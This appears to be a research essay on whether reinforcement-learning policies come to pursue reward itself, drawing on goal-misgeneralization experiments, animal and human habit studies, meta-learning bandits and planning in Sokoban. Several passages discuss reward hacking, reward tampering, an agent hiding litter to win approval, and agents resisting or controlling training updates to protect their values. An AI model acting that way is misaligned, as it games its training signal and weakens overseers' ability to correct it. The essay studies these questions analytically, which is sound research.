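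"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Its network chose each action from the current screen image, without access to earlier images or the reward. When the coin was moved to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dodged enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Agents retrained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

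Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved and jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that their own CoinRun agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues did see a slight effect, because their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

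Langosco and colleagues also compared the values PPO's critic assigned with what the policy did. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a visible coin. It gave its highest values when the agent stood just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So the policy was pursuing neither the coin nor its critic's estimate of reward.

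The researchers got similar results in other games. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys during training. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves and not just a means to reward.

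These experiments show that a competent policy can pursue a correlate of the rewarded event, even when the reward function is correct. They are much weaker evidence about whether a policy would pursue reward itself. "Go right" is about as simple as a goal can be, and the CoinRun agent had no concept of reward to adopt as a goal instead. The test also separated two features of the game but never separated the coin from the 10 points, so it could not have detected a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

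In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent could see its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing it for a wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then gave it a partner that always went to the wrong spheres. The agent followed that one too, and its score fell steadily, even though the losses appeared in its input. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. Every partner in training had been reliable, so the agent hadn't learned to stop following when it lost reward.

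### Selection and the evolution analogy

Turner rejects the common argument that training should produce policies that want reward because it selects for policies with high reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that get into later generations, so by the same reasoning it should have produced animals that try to maximise that fitness, but it did not. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about their number of descendants.

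Human evolution shows that selecting for something does not guarantee a product that pursues it. It is much weaker evidence about how likely a reward optimiser is, because our ancestors had no idea what a gene was, whereas a capable AI system may well know what reward is while it is still in training. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who accepts much of Turner's argument, thinks the analogy still has some force. He expects reward to be harder to learn as a goal because policies act on images and text, and reward isn't part of that input. Similarly, "care about genes" is harder to learn than "care about children". A critic replied that people also care about their legacy after death, which they never observe.

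Turner also claims that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. This is strictly true only if the accompanying feature is present exactly when reward is. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. But suppose a person presses the reward button when a room looks tidy, and the robot can push litter under a sofa. A policy that aims at the person's approval then earns more reward than one that aims at a clean floor.

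The critic who replied to Ngo made this a general objection. Doing the task leads people to believe that it is done, which leads to reward, which leads to an update. Human judgement is fallible, so in many training cases these events will not occur together, and in each of them the policy that tracks the later event scores higher. I think this is the most serious difficulty for the third step, but it only shows why training would favour policies that track the grader's judgement. Gradient descent still has to find such a policy, and a collection of narrow habits, such as pushing litter under sofas, might get nearly as much reward.

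### Can wider training separate the features?

In CoinRun, small changes to the coin's placement during training helped the agent learn to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level.

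Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when ordinary training can fail to do this. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top left corner. Call a level *distinguishing* if the best way to reach the corner can be a bad way to reach the cheese. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and

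$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then that policy could be one that always heads for the corner. The proof idea is short. Such a policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With 1% distinguishing levels and a tolerance of 0.02, training may never correct it. If 95% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each, its average return there will be more than 0.76 below the best possible.

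The theorem shows that this can happen, without saying how often it does. The same paper proves that a different objective would prevent it. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best return possible there,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is expected return. Minimax-regret training minimises regret against an adversary that chooses the levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. When the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best has an average shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type pursued the wrong goal less often than standard training, but did not avoid it in every case.

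Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is right even in rare levels. Without that assumption, wider training can count both for and against Turner's argument. If the reward signal is the button press, then levels where the robot can reach the button are distinguishing levels for "put litter in the bin" and "get the button pressed". An adversary that selects levels for high regret would choose them, and training on them would teach the robot to press the button. Varied training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward function rewards, which may not be what the designer wanted.

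Designers also have to know what to vary during training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which it collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters that were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters had gone, although shields had never earned it reward. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. In a more complex environment, it is hard to list in advance everything that will stay constant during training.

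Another remedy, besides varying the data, is to have a person choose between the possible reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that took unlabelled images from 50 CoinRun test levels and produced two candidates consistent with the original rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. After a person chose between them and the agent trained further on the chosen one, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

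### Would an agent protect its values?

Turner's fourth step applies to agents that can foresee the effects of training. Suppose the robot values clean floors and understands that pressing the button would make it more inclined to do so again. It can predict that it would then clean less in future, so it decides against pressing. Turner thinks people usually decline to stimulate their own reward circuits for the same reason.

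This assumes that the agent has stable values, a model of its own training and the ability to plan around both, none of which the CoinRun network had. It also assumes that the agent acquires those values before it tries the button. Turner accepts this last point. When he considers an agent that hits the button by chance early in training, he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does.

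An agent that wants to protect its values may still pay attention to reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, suggested that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent updates it didn't endorse. Ngo expects agents with other long-term goals to realise that earning high reward helps achieve them. He thinks that if everyone agrees reward will become a strong instrumental value, that is some reason to think it could become valued for itself, since the line between instrumental and terminal values is blurry in people.

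Evidence from people is hard to interpret here. Turner remarks in a footnote that most people would probably choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so this may not be a case of valuing reward. But it does suggest that people value more than the outcomes they were rewarded for.

### Who believed that agents want reward?

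Ngo mainly objected that the essay attacked a view few researchers held. He thought Turner had stated a sound point far too strongly, and that both alignment and mainstream reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked separately about the algorithm's target and the policy's target. Evan Hubinger, who had co-written a 2019 paper on the goals of learned systems, said the paper explicitly stated that nobody knew how to produce an agent that optimises a specified reward function.

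Turner disagreed, saying that he corrected the mistake every week and that a senior researcher had made it in private and then acknowledged it. As a public example, he cited "Reward is enough", a paper by well-known reinforcement learning researchers. Ngo pointed out that "Reward is enough" claims in its summary only that maximising reward is enough to drive intelligent behaviour, which can be true whatever the resulting agent wants. Turner reread the paper, decided it was less bad than he had thought and provisionally withdrew the comment.

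Turner says he himself held the view throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he blames it for thousands of hours he misdirected into proving theorems about power-seeking, and says the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same error in a foundational text. Whether researchers held the view affects how much earlier work the argument undermines, but not whether the argument is correct. I think Ngo has the better case on how much it undermines, because much of that work can be restated as a claim about what training selects for. Ngo also defends the ordinary practice of improving reward functions, since developers who reward an agent for lying should expect a less honest agent, whether or not it cares about reward.

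### Models that already know about reward

The second step assumes that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, which is false for language models. Before reinforcement learning, developers train them to predict enormous amounts of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning and stories about machines that seize their own reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He retracts the premise in his later essay on reward hacking, explaining that he had been picturing a robot with a button and hadn't understood how much language models know when reinforcement learning begins.

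In the litter example, $x_3$ can therefore be 1 from the start. If the network already predicts that dropping the can will earn a press, and that prediction helps select the action, then the first rewarded drop raises the press weight to 0.5, the same as the bin weight. Turner similarly says of his own argument that if reward strengthens the computations behind an action, it can strengthen computations about reward.

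Training on a broad range of tasks might give such computations an advantage, since solving mazes and writing sonnets need different skills but both earn reward. The essay raised this possibility in 2022, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more circumstances.

A model can know what "reward" means without that knowledge affecting its next action, in which case there is no particular reason for an update to strengthen that knowledge. It is also unclear what adopting reward as a goal would mean. Ngo lists several versions, including impressing the critic, getting high reward in the current episode only and getting the highest possible proportion of reward, and they would lead to different behaviour once training ended.

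There is some evidence that what a model has read affects how readily it reward hacks. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, the company's language model, tends to reward hack, but included no demonstrations. Depending on the documents, the models then reward hacked more or less often. Two models could therefore start reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and reward function, yet differ in how readily they game that function because of what they had read. The result is about behaviour, so it doesn't establish that any of the models valued reward.

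Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that always seeks reward. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimisers spontaneously, but for language models he can no longer base that prediction on their ignorance of reward.

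## Do model-free policies behave like habits?

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal keeps working for something it knows has lost its value. Many of them link the results to reinforcement learning, on the view that model-free learning produces habits, which persist when their outcome loses value, and model-based learning produces goal-directed behaviour, which changes at once. If the same were true of artificial policies, it would support Turner's claim about model-free methods, because a purely habitual policy would carry on as before when the reward moved elsewhere.

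### The lever and the pellets

Adams and Dickinson introduced the test in 1981. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats get the same pellets and the same drug, but far enough apart that they don't connect the two. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. If it did, the rats could learn during the test that pressing produces something they now dislike, and the test would measure that new learning.

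Moderately trained rats press less than the controls, so they must have combined two things they learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Adams found that rats trained long after they had mastered the task kept pressing. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes this persistence as a defining mark of a habit.

Long training isn't strictly necessary for habits to form, and it isn't always enough. Rats form habits sooner when food becomes available after unpredictable delays, so that extra presses earn little extra food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes rats that learned two actions for two different foods. Even after extensive training, they worked less for whichever food the experimenters had paired with a toxin.

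### Why a stored value goes out of date

Suppose a Q-learning rat has an entry of 0.9 for pressing the lever and 0.2 for grooming. Falling ill after eating the pellets changes neither entry, because the rat was not pressing or grooming at the time. When it returns to the lever, it presses, because that entry is still higher. With a step size of 0.1 and no food, each press lowers the entry by a tenth of its value, so it takes 15 presses to fall below 0.2. The rat would have behaved the same way if it had not fallen ill, which is why the experiment compares it with a control group.

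A model-based rat stores the chance that a press produces a pellet separately from the value of a pellet, and multiplies them when it has to choose:

$$V(\text{press}) = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) \times u(\text{pellet}).$$

If pressing yields a pellet with probability 0.9 and the pellet is worth 1, pressing is again worth 0.9. If illness changes the pellet's value to −1, pressing is worth −0.9, and the rat grooms instead without first having to press. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the difference as a trade-off, since a stored value takes little computation to look up but can change only through direct experience of the consequences.

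This explains why habits might exist, but not why they take time to form. A pure Q-learner would fail the devaluation test after any amount of training, whereas the rats failed only after a lot of training. The usual theory is therefore that animals have both systems, and that some process shifts control from one to the other.

Recent work on mice fits this picture fairly well. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) had mice press a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink. They held the animals' heads still so that later studies could follow individual neurons under a microscope. After initial training, one group had a one-hour session each day for two days, and another group did so for seven. In these sessions, drinks became available after unpredictable waits averaging 30 seconds. Before each ten-minute test without rewards,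 a mouse drank freely for 45 minutes. It was given either the flavour it had been earning or, to control for general fullness, the other flavour.

Among 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed the lever much less after filling up on their own flavour. Those with seven days showed no significant difference. In a second analysis of 39 mice, including some control animals from the first, the researchers used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to habits. The overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. Apparently they still knew what the lever produced, but the habit had been overriding that knowledge.

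A second test fits the stored-value account less well. For an hour, the drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, got fewer drinks as a result and were still pressing more the next day. Since rewards arrived throughout the hour, a Q-learner could have corrected its values. Either the mice learned very slowly or their habit depended on something besides a stored value.

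### How well does the link hold in people?

The evidence linking model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour is much better than the evidence linking model-free learning to habits. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, measured both kinds of learning in 90 people recruited online. In each round, participants chose between two images. Each choice led to its own second image 70% of the time and to the other choice's second image 30% of the time. The second image sometimes paid 25 cents.

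The two kinds of learner tend to choose differently after a rare transition. Suppose someone picks image A, sees the second image that usually follows B, and wins a coin. A model-free learner will tend to pick A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner will tend to switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to that second image.

Participants played one version of the game for gold coins and another for silver. After 200 rounds, they learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Each choice cost a cent, so it made sense to stop playing for that colour. The test had ten rounds per colour with no feedback. On average, people responded 3.4 more times for the valuable coins than for the worthless ones. This difference was about 1.3 larger for each standard deviation increase in a person's model-based learning, while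 the strength of their model-free learning had no detectable effect. A second experiment with 95 people, which tested the choice between the images themselves, showed the same pattern. Gillan and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from a null result, but they allow that model-free learning may have nothing to do with forming habits.

Longer training has also mostly failed to produce habits in people. A 2009 study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who trained for three days instead of one kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to produce such an effect, the last two being close copies of the 2009 experiment.

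| What people worked for | Participants | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal over two days |
| Coins that counted towards a prize | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal over three days |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | One day, about 1,900 presses | Three days, about 8,600 presses |
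| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | One day, about 2,100 presses | Three days, about 11,400 presses |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably weaken that effect. The noise experiment came closest to showing a weakening, since the group with 48 trials per signal seemed less sensitive to devaluation than the group with four, but the group with 96 did not. de Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits but override them, or that three days is too short to form one. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average.

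Two other teams also failed to reproduce the 2009 result, but most of their participants hardly adjusted to the devaluation even after one day of training, so the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students who earned diamonds and gold bars that counted towards a cash payment, then told the students that one of the two would now cost them money.

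Training for three days instead of one again produced no more habitual responding. Of the 107 participants, 71 (66%) clearly adjusted their behaviour, with a higher share after three days (77%) than after one (56%). Most of the remaining 36 adjusted a little. People who rated the devalued item as less unpleasant also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how far behaviour changed was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the other teams' data. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. But someone who keeps pressing for a snack they still want is behaving in a goal-directed way, and experimenters will wrongly count that as a habit unless they check whether the devaluation worked.

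*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) raises a more basic doubt about whether people's slow learning from reward is model-free reinforcement learning. It analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, who had to learn which of three keys went with each of two to six images and got feedback after every press. Each time a model-free learner makes a mistake, it should become less likely to repeat it. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were only a few images, but with six they mostly stopped doing so, and in two datasets their late errors tended to repeat earlier ones.

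The model that fitted best combined a fast but limited working memory, which used the feedback, with a slow process that strengthened whatever the person had just done. In simplified form, the slow process updates the strength $W$ of the chosen key $a$ for image $s$ by

$$W(s,a) \leftarrow W(s,a) + \alpha\,[1 - W(s,a)].$$

This is a standard value update in which the reward counts as 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. In simulations of a two-armed bandit, the slow process performed at chance on its own. When working memory directed enough choices to the better arm, the slow process learned a good policy from the repetition, and its behaviour resembled a model-free learner's.

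Collins doesn't rule out a model-free component that contributes little in these tasks. The study also didn't devalue any outcomes, so its evidence about habits is indirect. But other work points the same way. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that models which gradually update a single reward prediction couldn't explain a large dataset of human choices, and that the successful models needed richer memories of the past. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had already argued that habits are sequences of actions that run as a unit once a goal-directed process selects them. If either kind of account is right, human habits are poor evidence about what model-free algorithms produce.

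### Freezing an artificial policy

Researchers can test directly whether an artificial policy behaves like a habit, without relying on evidence from brains. They can train it, freeze its parameters, change the reward and see whether its behaviour changes. It is hard to design a change that gives an informative result.

The frozen litter robot kept filling the bin after its owner silently switched to rewarding the sack. A robot that planned every move would have done the same if its reward predictions were stored in its parameters and it saw nothing to contradict them. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, by contrast, had eaten the pellets and felt ill, so they had the information they needed. A fair test has to give the policy equivalent information, for instance through a lamp, a written message or the sight of the person rewarding somebody else for filling the sack. If an agent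 has a separate reward model, researchers could instead update only that model and leave everything else frozen.

Removing the reward signal is different from devaluing the outcome, and it has no effect on a frozen policy that doesn't receive the signal as input. In the rat experiments, the pellets stop during the test so that the rats can't learn about the devalued food by pressing. This is a little like freezing their parameters, but the rats still learn during the test, and they may press less because no food arrives, whether or not their food was devalued. Detecting an effect of devaluation therefore requires comparing the two groups. An experiment on a policy that receives its rewards as input needs a similar comparison, between a policy given a message that its usual outcome is no longer rewarded and one given the same message about an outcome it never pursues. It also needs a check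 that the policy has processed the message.

Even with those controls, a failure would show that the policy is insensitive to reward but not that it is habitual. The robot may have a habit of carrying litter to the bin, or it may be pursuing a clean floor, knowing that the bin no longer earns a press. To find out which, the experimenter could block the bin and leave another way of clearing the floor. A robot that immediately took the other route would be goal-directed about litter and indifferent to reward, which is closer to what Turner predicts than a habit is.

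A pass shows that the policy is reward-sensitive, but it doesn't show that the policy plans. In the earlier example of two bins and a lamp, ordinary Q-learning can treat the lamp as part of the state and end up with these entries for a robot holding a can:

| Lamp | Value of left bin | Value of right bin |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

After training, the experimenter freezes the table and switches the lamp from left to right. The robot changes bins at once, although it has no model of the room and never compares plans. The same goes for any policy that takes its goal as an input, written

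$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g),$$

where $g$ might be a location, an instruction or a description of what currently earns reward. Model-free training on many values of $g$ can teach the network a suitable response to each. A recurrent policy that receives its past rewards can also pass.

The rats' task was harder because they had never pressed the lever while pellets were bad and so had no practised response to use, whereas the robot had trained under both settings of the lamp. A closer equivalent would introduce a third bin with its own lamp, or reveal a new reward rule at a point where the robot can't yet act on it. The table would have no useful entry for the new case. A neural network that had learned to go to whichever bin is lit might still succeed, so passing this test would be better evidence of flexibility but would not prove that the robot was using search.

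Passing the test also doesn't show that the policy values reward itself. A robot that only wants a clean floor could follow the lamp too, so the experimenter would still need Turner's test, in which the robot must choose between the press and the clean floor.

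## Can model-free training produce a policy that plans or tracks reward?

Turner's 2023 note limited his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, but Gwern argues that even the narrower claim fails. A model-free algorithm can train a network that runs its own learning procedure, which may be model-based and may aim at reward. REINFORCE doesn't use a model or plan, but the networks it trains may do both. Gwern compares this to evolution, which produced humans who can plan even though it can't plan itself.

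Gwern gives the example of two networks trained with the same algorithm on a two-armed bandit. One network has no memory and no inputs. If the left arm gives reward during training, this network learns to pull left. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right arm, the network keeps pulling left. Even if training resumes, it has to unlearn the old choice first, like the softmax policy that needed about 165 steps to reverse. Gwern agrees with Turner that reward is not this network's target.

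The other network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. If the payoff moved often enough during training, this network responds differently to a switch. Even with its parameters frozen, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets nothing, and abruptly changes to the other arm.

### A bandit that switches

Bayes' rule gives the best time to change arms. Suppose that exactly one arm is good at any time. The good arm fails to pay on 10% of pulls and the bad arm fails on 90%. After each pull there is a 5% chance that the arms swap roles. Let $b$ be the probability, given the rewards so far, that the arm the policy has been pulling is the good one. After a failure, the new probability is

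$$b' = \frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b + 0.9\,(1-b)}.$$

Before a pull, the belief can be at most $b = 0.95$, because the arms may always have just swapped. From there, one failure lowers it to $0.095/(0.095+0.045)$, or about 68%. The current arm is still more likely to be the better one, so the policy should stay. The chance of a swap before the next pull lowers the belief slightly, to 66%, and a second failure lowers it to about 18%, so the policy should then change arms. If the second pull had succeeded, the belief would have returned to about 95%, so a single failure has little lasting effect.

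A policy that always pulls the same arm earns an average of 0.5 per pull in this bandit, because its arm is good only half the time. A policy that changes arms after two failures in a row earns about 0.81. Training therefore pushes a network with access to its past rewards towards using them, even though the update rule doesn't refer to beliefs or switching arms.

A quick switch is good evidence that a frozen policy is reward-sensitive, but weak evidence about whether it contains a model. The rule about two failures produces mostly the same choices as the Bayesian calculation, and it needs only a counter. Gwern describes the recurrent network as having learned a Bayesian, model-based algorithm "for which reward is the optimization target", but accepts that a simple rule of this sort could replace the network once the problem is solved.

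### What the experiments found

In the original experiments, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) trained a small recurrent network with a model-free actor-critic method, which combines a policy gradient with a critic. At each step the network received its last action and last reward. Training covered 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, and each episode had a new pair of arms with random payoff rates. The researchers then froze the parameters and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

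Within each episode, the frozen network learned which arm was better. It lost less reward while learning than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show the method's best rather than typical performance. A network trained without the reward input performed at chance.

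Another of their bandits is close to Gwern's example. The payoff rates changed during each episode, slowly in some and quickly in others, and the network could infer which kind of episode it was in only from its rewards. It adjusted faster when the rates changed quickly, and it did better than a simple learner with the best fixed learning rate.

The network could also give up reward now for more reward later. In a bandit with eleven arms and episodes of five pulls, one arm gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount showed which arm gave 5. The network learned to pull the informative arm once and then pull the arm that gave 5 for the rest of the episode. This earns an average of 20.55 per episode, compared with 11 for trying the other ten arms one at a time and staying with the best.

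The researchers also used a version of the two-step game that Gillan and colleagues had used to measure model-based learning in people. When a rare transition led to a win, the network tended to switch its first choice, as a model-based learner would. By the usual standards of neuroscience, model-free training had produced model-based behaviour. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the network could have learned a fixed rule, such as "if the second image on the left gave a reward, choose A", without looking ahead.

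*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) developed the same idea independently. Its recurrent network also received its own actions and rewards, and kept its internal state from one episode of a task to the next. On new tasks, it performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because a slow learning algorithm produces a policy that is itself a fast learning procedure.

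In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested how close such a network comes to exact Bayesian reasoning on ten prediction problems and four bandit problems whose optimal policy can be computed. After training, the networks earned almost the same reward in the bandits as the optimal policy.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained network and the exact Bayesian agent. In a bandit with fixed payoff rates and rewards of 0 or 1, the Bayesian agent only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. They trained a translator between the two agents' states and found that the Bayesian agent could reproduce the network's computation well. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the network keeps details that the Bayesian agent discards, such as the order of events. However, in the bandit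 problems even untrained networks had states that translated well, since a large random network tends to record everything it receives. The match in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than the match in internal states.

### When does a policy learn to track reward?

These results depend on the policy having memory, receiving reward or some indication of it as input, and training on tasks in which the rewarded action varies.

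Memory usually means a recurrent state or a record of earlier steps. Gwern suggests that a large network without either might learn to use its parameter updates as memory if it stays in training through many switches. This wouldn't help it once its parameters were frozen.

The input can also be information about which action is rewarded, rather than the reward itself. Gwern notes that a network whose input shows which arm is rewarded would learn to use this, and could then change arms without a single failure. The lamp that showed the litter robot which bin earned a press is the same kind of input.

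Remembering past rewards helps a policy only if the best action varies between training episodes. If the left arm is good in every episode, a policy that always pulls left earns 0.9 per pull, and memory can't improve on that. A lack of such variation may be why Shah and colleagues' agent ignored its past rewards when it followed an unreliable partner.

The learned procedure is also suited to the particular kind of tasks the network trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose payoff rates always added up to 1, so that a failure on one arm was evidence for the other. On pairs with unrelated rates, these networks did worse than networks that had trained on unrelated rates. Training does not always succeed, either. In a harder task, the network had to remember which of two unfamiliar pictures gave a reward, and only 43% of runs reached the maximum score even with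 the best settings.

### Reward as evidence and reward as a goal

The recurrent networks are reward-sensitive, which makes them clear counterexamples to the idea that policy gradients produce only habits. But the bandit experiments can't show whether the networks are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. Turner's test has an agent choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task unrewarded. The only task in a bandit is collecting reward, so these experiments can't offer that choice.

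Suppose the litter robot received a record of past button presses, and training often changed which bin earned them. The frozen robot could then learn within a few trips which bin to use today. As with the lamp, this behaviour would not show whether the robot cared about the presses themselves or used them only as evidence about where litter should go.

We can only tell the two apart if the robot can reach the button. If the robot could press the button for reward in some training episodes, the button would be one more arm of the bandit. The frozen policy would probably learn to press it whenever that paid best and leave the litter on the floor, as a reward optimiser would. If the button was never within reach in training, the bandit results tell us little about what the robot would do.

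Such a policy tracks an observation that matched the reward signal during training, when the number on its input was the same one the learning algorithm used. After training, an engineer could feed it false numbers, and the policy would follow them because it has no other access to reward. For many practical purposes, the distinction between the observation and the reward signal matters little, but it is important for questions about tampering, where the two can differ.

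### Planning in Sokoban

The bandit networks track reward, but there is no clear evidence that they plan. The best evidence that model-free training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network on Sokoban. They didn't give the network a model of the game or a search procedure. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step. The network's internal state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers each run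 three times before every move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. They took this as a sign of planning, but they looked only at behaviour, and a set of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same pattern.

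In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide its actions. They looked for each of these steps in turn.

To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". They did far better than similar classifiers given only the picture of the board. The network had therefore computed a good deal of information about the agent's future moves that a simple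 classifier couldn't have computed from the board alone.

Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples of evaluation are qualitative, but they are supported by a measurement showing that the decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour steadily better over five extra thinking steps.

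The strongest evidence comes from changing the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probes' directions to the network's internal state to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent or a box towards the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random directions of similar size instead.

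| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random directions | Box takes the long route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions sometimes worked too, and their success rates varied widely, so the margin over them is less certain for boxes in the first layer than elsewhere. Overall, though, the agent usually carried out the plan the researchers wrote into it. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time, as one would expect if it used that time to improve them.

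In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and could predict some of its box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that it sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo. Its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to have learned to take extra steps to get more time to plan.

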